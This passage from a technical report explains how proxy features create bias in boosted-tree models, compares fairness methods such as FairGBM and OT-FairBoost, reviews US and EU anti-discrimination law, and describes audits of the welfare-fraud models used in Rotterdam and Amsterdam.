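Sometimes only part of a feature reveals group membership, and the lender can keep the rest. Sharma gives the example of credit history length, which can reveal an applicant's age. Capping long histories at some maximum hides who is oldest but still separates new borrowers from established ones. Merging categories works the same way. Suppose 29% of people without a diploma belong to a protected group, compared with 12% of people whose education ended with a diploma, and there are twice as many of the latter. Merging the two levels lowers the share to about 18%, below the 28% threshold that education had exceeded.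 The model can no longer distinguish the two levels, even where the difference matters for income.

### Adjusting the feature

Sharma's feature adjuster automates this kind of compromise. It adds a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other features:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features).

The developer needs group labels to train the function g, but not to apply it afterwards. Training looks for corrections that make the most revealing region of the feature less revealing while changing the values as little as possible. It minimises

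M² + λ × (1/n) Σ δᵢ²,

where M is a smoothed version of the highest group share in any region, δᵢ is the correction for person i, and λ sets the price of large corrections. The smoothing is necessary because a person's move from one region to the next changes the shares in a jump, which gives the training no direction to follow. Sharma instead spreads each person over several neighbouring regions and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation.

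In tests on artificial data, all features that had failed the proxy test passed it after adjustment. When the feature was a strong predictor, adjusters built from boosted trees kept 79% to 90% of the AUC that removing the feature would have lost, and those built from neural networks kept 68% to 88%. The table shows the results for education in California, with λ = 0.05 for both adjusters.

| Version of education | Highest group share | AUC above removal |
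|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| With random noise | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted by boosted trees | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

Both adjusters avoided roughly three quarters of the accuracy loss that removing proxies would have caused. Random noise avoided almost none of that loss and hid much less information about the group.

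However, the adjustment does not reduce the information in the full set of features. The final model receives the adjusted value and all the other features, so a flexible enough ensemble could learn the correction and undo it. Because the proxy is now a combination of features, screening them one at a time would show an improvement, but a sufficiently flexible audit model that predicts group membership from all the features would score the same before and after.

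Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses only simple proxies. The experiments measured the feature's group share and the model's AUC, not approval rates or error rates, so they do not show that adjustment narrows any gap between groups. A lender using the method should measure those gaps itself.

### Limiting depth and interactions

A lender can also keep every feature and restrict how the trees combine them. In the running example, limiting boosted trees to one split each lowers accuracy as much as deleting X₁, but the model would keep anything that X₁ and X₂ contributed separately. XGBoost's interaction constraints are more selective and can stop X₁ and X₂ from interacting while letting other features interact. A similar constraint on zip code and interest would rule out the masked loan tree.

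These limits don't prevent the model from using a simple proxy, which takes only a single split, or many weak proxies whose effects add up. Also, if X₃ duplicates X₁, the model can combine X₃ with X₂ instead, so the constraint has to cover every copy. A general depth limit is even cruder, because one that rules out pairs like X₁ and X₂ also rules out every legitimate interaction.

### Penalising splits that reveal the group

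Raff and colleagues changed the rule by which trees choose their splits. Their Fair Forests method scores each possible split by

gain in predicting the outcome − gain in predicting the group,

with both gains measured as reductions in Gini impurity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the running example, once a tree has split on X₁, splitting on X₂ gains 0.026 for default and 0.64 for the group. The score is −0.61, so a tree that requires a positive score stops there. The rule can detect this complex proxy because it recalculates the group gain within each branch.

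On the 1994 census data, the method reduced the difference between the average predictions for men and women from 0.304 to zero, while accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.3%. The fair forests apparently achieved this equality by giving everyone the same prediction. About 75% of people in these data have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be about as accurate. The same seems to have happened on the German credit data, where accuracy was 70.0%, exactly the share of good risks, whichever feature the researchers chose to protect.

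The rule also did not remove the proxy. In the fair forest for the census data, the relationship column, which contains "husband" and "wife", remained the most important feature, while education and capital gains lost most of their importance. Raff and colleagues note that a tree can still choose a revealing feature if no other split scores better. Their rule, now mainly of historical interest, is easy to use because it has no setting for how much weight to give fairness, but this also means developers cannot accept a small fairness gap in exchange for a useful model.

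### Adding a fairness term to boosting

Gradient boosting offers a more flexible approach, because the developer can redefine the error that each new tree corrects. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, added an adversary, a neural network that tries to predict each person's group from the model's prediction. The trees minimise

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss,

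so they gain by making the adversary fail. After each tree, the software retrains the adversary on the new predictions. To target equalized odds instead of demographic parity, the adversary also receives the true outcome.

On the census data, the rate of high-income predictions for women rose from 32.6% to 90.3% of the rate for men, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.9%. When the researchers targeted equalized odds, accuracy fell only to 86.4%, and the gaps in false positive and false negative rates fell from 6 and 7 percentage points to 2 each.

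An invented car insurance example shows how removing dependence on a proxy can reduce accuracy. Claims depend on drivers' aggression and inattention, which the insurer cannot observe. Car colour is related to both aggression and gender. Ordinary boosting predicted claims one and a half times as often for men as for women, although gender was unrelated to claims. Adversarial training nearly equalised the rates, but accuracy fell by 10 points because the model largely stopped using colour and so lost information about aggression. The aim of group-averaged predictions would be to keep that information and remove only the inference about gender.

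Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2023), in *FairGBM*, let the developer set a maximum gap directly. Their method looks for a model f that minimises

L(f) + Σ λᵢ cᵢ(f),

where L is the prediction loss and cᵢ is the amount by which a gap exceeds its limit. After each tree, the software raises λᵢ if the gap is still too large and lowers it if the gap is within the limit, so the developer does not have to guess the right weight.

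Error rates change in jumps as people's scores cross the cut-off, so the software cannot use them to fit trees. FairGBM fits the trees with smooth stand-ins for the error rates and uses the true rates to update the weights. Cruz and colleagues call these stand-ins "proxy functions", but they are unrelated to proxy features.

In tests on census data covering 1.6 million people, *FairGBM* raised the ratio between men's and women's false negative rates from 74.6% to 99.3%. Its accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 81.1% for ordinary boosting, and training took about twice as long. The developers chose both models by a score weighted 75% on accuracy and 25% on fairness, so the ordinary model was not the most accurate one available.

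The adversary for demographic parity and the constraints in FairGBM assess only the model's results. Neither would penalize the masked loan tree, because its approval rates are already equal. A lender that wants to eliminate proxy use still has to search the trained model for it.

### The current comparison

Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) point out in *OT-FairBoost* that an adversary can remove only the differences it detects, and that FairGBM fits its trees only to an approximation of the error rates. Their own method penalises the distance between the two groups' predictions. To measure this distance, it ranks the people in each group by prediction, pairs those at the same rank across groups, and averages the squared differences between their predictions. For equalized odds, it compares only people with the same outcome.

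They tested several methods on census data from Tennessee, with income as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute. The table gives the equalized odds gap in percentage points. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which rises when a model finds more of the high earners with fewer false alarms.

| Method | Equalized odds gap | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting (LightGBM) | 22.7 | 77.3 |
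| Repeated reweighting (exponentiated gradient) | 7.4 | 60.6 |
| FairGBM | 9.2 | 76.2 |
| OT-FairBoost | 3.1 | 77.4 |

OT-FairBoost has therefore surpassed FairGBM on this task. The comparison included only methods that work with LightGBM, so it left out Fair Forests and the adversarial method.

Bringing predictions closer together does not always make decisions more equal. In the running example, adding this penalty to the squared error with a weight of 1 moves the tree's two predictions from 28% and 12% to about 22% and 18%. A lender that still refuses everyone above 20% would refuse the same people as before, and the gap in refusal rates would remain 80 points.

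A dataset of more than a million job advertisements shows a similar problem with ratios. OT-FairBoost raised the lower group's selection rate from 81% to 94% of the other group's, but the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.30 percentage points. These figures imply that the model selected roughly three times as many people as before.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares XGBoost with large pretrained tabular models that the researchers trained to be fair. Averaged over 12 tasks, the pretrained models' demographic parity gaps were 48% to 89% smaller than XGBoost's, and their accuracy was 3.5% to 9.2% lower. The XGBoost models had no fairness term, so the result does not show how the pretrained models compare with OT-FairBoost.

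### Fairness by way of irrelevant features

Most of these methods use group labels during training but produce a model that does not use them once deployed. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model can still work through proxies. If the developer demands equal outcomes, a model without group labels has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

One demonstration uses artificial hiring data in which past decisions depended only on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. A constrained blind model nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old process would have rejected.

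The pair of features from the running example could have the same effect in a tree ensemble. Suppose default depends only on income, and 400 of 1,000 applicants in Group 1 have low incomes, compared with 200 of 1,000 in Group 0. Within each group, income is unrelated to whether the answers to X₁ and X₂ match. An ordinary model would not use the answers and would refuse everyone with a low income. A blind model that must refuse both groups at the same rate can refuse every low-income applicant whose answers differ and 41% of those whose answers match, which is 188 people in each group.

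| Low-income applicants | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers match | 148 of 360 refused | 8 of 20 refused |
| Answers differ | 40 of 40 refused | 180 of 180 refused |

The 40 people in the lower left cell belong to the group the constraint was meant to help, and they are no riskier than the 360 above them. The fairness constraint has created proxy use in a model that had none. It also gives the developer an incentive to add more features that reveal the group, even if they don't help predict default.

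The effect can be small with real data. Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme and changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59). The constraint changed 43 decisions from acceptance to rejection, and 5 of those applicants were women whose other features were more typical of men.

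Their alternative is to use group membership openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. They proved that if the true probabilities are known, this is the most accurate way to reach any given pair of approval rates, so a blind model can at best equal it. Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, so a stronger applicant never loses out to a weaker one from the same group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) supports this with experiments on census data, in which separate cut-offs on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method compared at every level of fairness.

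### Reasons to keep the model blind

The main reply is that applying a different cut-off to each race is an explicit difference in treatment, which US law generally prohibits in lending and employment. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that training with group data but deploying a blind model fits the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about New Haven firefighters. They read the decision as leaving room to design a fair test in advance. But they argue that if the features reveal the group completely, a blind model that reconstructs it should be no less suspect in law than one that uses it directly.

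Separate cut-offs are also harder to use in practice, because they require every applicant's group at the time of the decision, and US lenders generally cannot collect race for loans other than mortgages. A blind model needs group labels only for its training data, where a survey or an estimate may be enough.

The advantage of using the group is also less certain in practice than in the proof, because real models only estimate the probabilities. In tests by Shilova and colleagues, a method that used each person's sex to align the two groups' scores closed the demographic parity gap, with a ranking score of 74.3. OT-FairBoost, a blind method, left a gap of 1.4 points and scored 75.6. This result shows that a blind method can be competitive. It does not contradict *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, because the group-aware method enforced a stricter kind of equality than separate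 cut-offs do.

A lender that chooses a blind model can reduce the harm Lipton and colleagues describe. Before training with a fairness term, it should delete features, such as hair length, that reveal the group but don't help predict the outcome within either group. After training, it should list everyone whose decision the fairness term changed and compare them with others in the same group. If people with the same risk get different decisions because of features like X₁ and X₂, the model is using a proxy.

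### US federal and state law

US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. According to Rouzer, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's disputed changes to its credit rules eliminated or narrowed three protections. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing it by August.

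The ban on disparate treatment remains. For mortgages, the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* ruling still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

The agencies have also restricted lending that takes group membership into account. Special purpose credit programmes had let lenders direct credit to underserved groups. The consumer bureau withdrew its 2020 advice on setting them up, calling it outdated (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August 2026, seven agencies rescinded guidance that had encouraged the programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) describes the agencies' new position as a prohibition and reports that some banks had already closed their programmes.

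In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois, took the opposite view in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact liability still applies under federal and state law, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Under disparate impact liability, a practice can be unlawful if it unnecessarily harms a group when a less harmful option is available. The guidance covers lending, employment and housing. It creates no new duties, but it tells lenders what these officials intend to enforce.

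### European law

EU directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination based on race or sex in credit, including through proxies inextricably linked to those traits. They cover age mainly in employment, though national laws often go further.

European lenders also face limits on the data they need for testing and training. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. It does not list sex and age as specially protected data, so a lender can more easily train a model with a fairness term for sex or age than for ethnicity.

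The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires providers to examine their training data for bias. It allows them to process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a lender should check which duties already apply.

### How the law affects the choice

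For a US lender, separate cut-offs by race are the riskiest option because they explicitly treat applicants differently, and the agencies have turned against programmes that might have justified them. Removing a proxy is the simplest answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but if the gap between groups remains, it is no defence against a claim of disparate impact in a state that enforces that doctrine.

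Training with a fairness term can reduce that gap without making group membership an input to the deployed model. But Sharma notes that the legality of using group data this way is unsettled, and the same uncertainty applies to the feature adjuster. A lender faces less legal risk if it trains several ordinary models without group data and uses that data only to compare them. This is a search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose with less harm to a group.

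The amount of accuracy such an alternative may lose is disputed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. In the running example, deleting X₁ closes an 80-point gap, but the resulting model does not qualify under this strict definition because the deletion raises the mean squared error from 0.214 to 0.220 in Group 1 and from 0.094 to 0.100 in Group 0.

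*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses a looser definition, which requires the alternative to perform the task with notably less disproportionate harm. The model without X₁ would probably meet it, though a lender might argue that any loss of accuracy defeats its business purpose. A court or regulator would have to decide whether a difference of 0.006 justifies refusing 90% of one group.

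The 2025 paper also recommends that developers compare different types of model, in addition to trying different settings for one type as they usually do. In its example of mortgage lending, the lender has to set a reasonable budget for the search because the number of possible models is practically unlimited.

Even a search over model settings can improve fairness. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 ordinary boosted models, with no fairness term, to detect fraud in bank account applications. The models could block at most 5% of legitimate customers. For the models that caught the most fraud, the lower of two age groups' false positive rates was about 33% of the higher. Selecting models partly for fairness raised this ratio to about 67% on new data, though it varied by about 15 percentage points in either direction between repetitions.

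A lender that compares 100 models will find some with small gaps by chance. It should choose a model using one set of applicants and measure that model's gap on another. It should also record which alternatives it rejected and why, since the attorneys general may ask whether a less harmful option was available.

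## Auditing real systems: welfare checks in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a boosted-tree model to decide which welfare cases to investigate, and both cities let journalists examine their models. Such access is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent researchers have evaluated comparatively few of the systems that public bodies use. Rotterdam's model used gender and age directly, along with many inputs that can stand in for ethnicity. Amsterdam's model left out gender, age and nationality but still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

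### Access to Rotterdam's model

From 2017, Rotterdam scored about 30,000 welfare recipients for the risk that they were breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the scoring system, and the city took over development in 2018. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, while investigators searched the homes of others.

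The model used gradient boosting, with 500 trees and 315 inputs. The inputs included gender, age, district and about 20 measures of language, but not race, ethnicity or place of birth.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the model with WIRED. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam released its code. It also sent the list of inputs and its own performance evaluations, and later, facing possible court action, handed over the trained model file. With that file, the journalists could enter any set of characteristics and get the score the city's software would have produced.

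Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a chart of each variable. The page's source code contained the records of 12,707 real people, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. The journalists used the records for the audit and planned to delete them after publication. The records did not show who had broken the rules, so the audit could measure how often the model flagged each group but not how often it was wrong.

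### Changing one characteristic at a time

Lighthouse Reports made two kinds of comparison. The simple one compared the scores of real people, such as the men and women in the training data. For the controlled one, the journalists copied the whole dataset, made everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman, and scored both copies. The share of people the model flags when everyone has the value a is

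(1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ, a) > t],

where f is the model, xᵢ stands for person i's other characteristics, and 1[…] is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold t and 0 otherwise. The journalists set t so that the model flagged 10% of the people in the original data.

Some inputs have to change together. For example, a parent must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data. They also repeated the tests on artificial records with similar patterns, and most results were similar.

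| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed were almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as if they had passed 720 days earlier |
| All measures of Dutch proficiency | Not reported | About 2.2 times as likely with poor Dutch as with good Dutch |
| Parenthood | Parents were slightly more than twice as likely to be flagged | 10.9% flagged if everyone had one child |
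| Gender | Women's average score was 0.01 higher | Women's average score was almost 0.02 higher, and they were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |

The simple comparison understated the effect of gender. Being a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, but women's other characteristics lowered it by about 0.01. In the artificial data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although being a woman still raised the score when all other characteristics were held fixed.

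For parenthood, the simple comparison overstated the direct effect. Giving everyone one child in the data raised the share of people flagged only from 10% to 10.9%. Most of the gap between parents and other people therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

### Direct use and stand-ins for ethnicity

The controlled comparison is strong evidence that the model used gender and age directly. Age had the largest effect of any input. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. The city had given the model both characteristics, so no proxy is needed to explain these effects.

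Language is different because the model had no record of ethnicity. Changing the language-skill inputs shows that the model used them, but showing that they stand in for ethnicity requires other evidence. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background and 9% a Western one. Rotterdam would not give the journalists its own figures.

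The link is also imperfect. The model flagged Turkish speakers less often than average, so it did not treat all migrant groups alike. For about half of the people in the data, the field for spoken language contained a zero, and the city did not know what the zero meant.

Poor Dutch might also predict rule-breaking within every ethnic group, because people who struggle with official letters make more mistakes on forms. In that case, the language inputs would disadvantage migrants even though the model was not using them to infer ethnicity. Telling the two explanations apart requires the within-group comparison described earlier, but the journalists had no data on ethnicity or violations.

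Deleting the language test from the inputs would not have removed all information about language skills, because the model also used caseworkers' judgments and comments. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the test would take longer to find a job, and they were less likely to comment on the attitude of people with poor Dutch. The comment fields recorded only whether a caseworker had written something, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

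### Changing a bundle of characteristics

The journalists also changed several characteristics together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of the WIRED article, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815th out of 30,000. A higher number means a higher risk, and people whose number was above about 27,000 were likely to be investigated. The article then changes his characteristics step by step to create two invented people, a single mother called Sara and an Iraqi migrant called Yusef.

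| Invented person | Change | Places moved towards investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Sara | Female | 4,542 |
| Sara | Two children | 2,134 |
| Sara | Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Sara | Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 |
| Yusef | Speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 |
| Yusef | Lives with roommates in a mostly migrant area | 5,245 |
| Yusef | Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 |

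Sara and Yusef both end up ranked at about 28,700. The ranks are approximate because the journalists did not have the city's real list, so they generated 30,000 scores from the mean and spread that Rotterdam had given them. Because features interact, the size of each step may also depend on the order of the changes.

The journalists then applied such bundles of traits to everyone in the training data. The model flagged more than 26% of people when they all had the traits of migrant mothers, over five times the share it flagged when they all had the traits of single Dutch men.

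A bundle can reveal an interaction that single changes miss. In the running example, making everyone answer "yes" to X₁ leaves the refusal rate at 50%, but making everyone answer "yes" to both questions raises it to 100%. But the auditor has to choose the right pair. The journalists built their bundles partly from characteristics that had raised scores on their own, so they could easily have missed a pair like X₁ and X₂.

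### Problems in Rotterdam's training data

Some of the disparities may have come from the way the city chose people for its training data. It chose some at random but investigated others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a category it was checking that year, such as men in a particular area. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients.

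Suppose 20% of both men and women break the rules. If the city checks men at random but investigates women only after tips, and half of the tips are correct, the violation rates in the training data will be 20% for men and 50% for women. A model with gender as an input will then give women higher scores without using any proxy. Lighthouse Reports had no evidence that the city treated men and women this way, but the mixture of selection methods made some distortion of this kind likely.

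The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. With 52 people, the margin of error on a violation rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points. Age was still the most important input, so young people's high scores were based on very little evidence.

The training label combined fraud with honest mistakes, such as failing to report a change in living arrangements. A model can predict this label accurately and still be poor at detecting fraud.

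The model did not predict well. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". By either assessment, the city would have lost little accuracy by removing doubtful inputs.

### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city never ran this test, but it ran similar ones and found that some groups were over-represented. It changed the inputs four times, removing some proxies, before it suspended the model in 2021. The official Algorithm Register entry, *reexamining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the end date.

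The suspension came before the journalists published their findings. According to a second WIRED article, also on the Pulitzer Center's website, the suspension followed an outside audit, which found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some inputs risked biased results. The city's executive accepted all the recommendations in *gekleurde technologie*, the 2021 report by Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the local court of audit.

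When Lighthouse Reports presented its results, the city accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It also agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check screened new welfare applications, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving welfare. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications warranted further investigation.

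The model had 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and postcode. They also dropped age after criticism from the Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which uses small boosted trees to learn a separate curve for each feature and adds the results:

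log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Staff can plot each curve and see how much a feature adds to an applicant's score. Developers can include terms for selected pairs of features. Without such terms, the model has the same limits as boosted one-split trees, so it can use simple proxies but not complex ones like the pair in the running example.

According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check, one employee would first check whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A second employee would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

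### Bias tests before and after reweighting

Amsterdam quickly gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents it asked for. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals for each group. The table shows the results for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not deserve investigation.

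| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that city staff judged 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data to deserve investigation. This difference in base rates helps explain why the measures disagree.

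The city chose to equalise the second measure, wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When base rates differ, this choice can leave applicants who do not deserve investigation more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, such an applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if non-Dutch.

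By the city's measure, the first model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. It produced these gaps even though neither nationality nor gender was an input. Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

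To correct the model, the city changed the weight of each past case in the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the outcome, so features that reveal nationality became less useful for prediction. The retrained model still did not use nationality as an input.

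Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants by the city's measure. It did not remove the gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct. Groups also came to differ substantially more in the share of their flags that were wrong. The first model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not covered parenthood.

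The result for parents was not inevitable, although Lighthouse Reports describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all the error measures at once, but improving one measure does not have to worsen the others.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

Amsterdam tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's register entry had listed it for April to July. The table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage, by the city's measure.

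| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists could not determine why the pattern reversed. The city had reweighted by nationality, which might have overcorrected that gap, but it had made no correction for gender. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones. The results also depended on the investigators who decided whether each flag was right. If they found fault more readily with one group, more of that group's flags would have counted as correct. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to interpretation.

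Chance could also explain the gender gap. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference of 3.3 points is within the margin of error of about 3.7. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Unless the city publishes the margins, no one can judge how firmly the pilot established a new bias.

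The model also flagged more applications than the city had intended, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Rotterdam's training data had a similar imbalance, but it mattered less there because the city investigated a fixed number of the highest-ranked people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced investigations in Amsterdam, but it might not have closed the gaps between groups.

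In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a model with such a bias. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another 12 months to improve it.

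Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that dropping it meant returning to caseworkers who were also biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start. He argued that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. The Participation Council called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

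### Which characteristics a city should use

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, asked a commission of five people from universities, ombudsman's offices and local government to judge the inputs that Rotterdam had used. In its non-binding advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the commission accepted risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. It approved six of the 17 characteristics it considered.

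| Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|
| Age | Gender |
| Missed appointments with the city | Postcode or district |
| Reminders to supply information | Low literacy |
| Participation in a programme leading to work | Number of children |
| Type of household | ADHD |
| Reduced benefit because of shared housing costs | Visits to a psychologist |
| | Sector of work experience |
| | Assertiveness |
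| | Professional appearance |
| | Reason for an appointment with the city |
| | Type of contact, such as email or telephone |

The commission considered whether a characteristic was legally protected, could be a proxy for one that was, or had a reasonable connection with the purpose of the check. It rejected postcode and low literacy because they could be proxies for origin, and it rejected assertiveness because caseworkers cannot measure it objectively. Work experience is unreliable because the job market changes from year to year. A missed appointment is relevant because it can show that a person is not cooperating.

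The purpose of the check affects these judgements. Low literacy may well predict mistakes on a form, but the commission rejected its use in checks that people experience as an accusation. It would give a city more freedom to use low literacy to offer help.

A model can use an approved characteristic unfairly, so a city would still have to test the trained model. Age is on the approved list, but only 52 of the cases used to train Rotterdam's model involved young people. Household type is also on the list, but living with roommates helped move Yusef up the ranking.

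The commission also objected to XGBoost, which it names as the method Rotterdam used. Lighthouse Reports calls the model only a gradient boosting machine, but the objection applies to any kind of gradient boosting. When a score combines hundreds of trees, the city can't give a resident a simple reason for their selection. It could say only that a certain number of trees selected them because of their age and others because of their household. El Aazani and colleagues argue that this makes it practically impossible to challenge the decision. They prefer a rule that lets the city tell people they were selected for being in a certain age range and type of household, and suggest using simpler methods, such as logistic regression, to find the criteria.

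The case for this advice is strong where a complex model is hardly more accurate than random selection, as in Rotterdam. But a simple rule can also discriminate through a proxy, as the commission acknowledges, and a readable model can still have gaps between groups, as Amsterdam's did. A ban on XGBoost would make decisions easier to challenge without necessarily making them fairer.

The commission therefore also recommends changing the profiles regularly and continuing to investigate some people at random. If a city investigates only the people its model flags, it finds more violations among them, and training the model on those results can raise their scores further. A random sample provides violation rates that do not depend on whom the model flagged earlier.

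### Matching the audit steps to the tests

The two audits and the commission's advice used several of the tests described in earlier sections, though not always in the same form.

| Step | Kind of test | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing how often Rotterdam's model flagged real groups | Demographic parity gap | Which groups faced more investigations |
| Changing one characteristic for everyone in Rotterdam's data | Influence of an input | Whether the model used that characteristic |
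| Changing a bundle of characteristics | Joint influence of several inputs | The combined effect of characteristics the auditor had chosen |
| Correlating Rotterdam's inputs with each other | Feature screening | Which inputs overlapped with language skills |
| Counting wrongly flagged applicants in Amsterdam | Comparison of error rates | Which groups bore more of the mistakes, as judged by city staff |
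| Testing Amsterdam's model before and after reweighting | Comparison of two trained models | How reweighting changed each gap |
| Running the live pilot | Error rates on new applicants | Whether the earlier improvement lasted |
| Judging 17 characteristics | Review of relevance and legitimacy | Which inputs a city could defend using |

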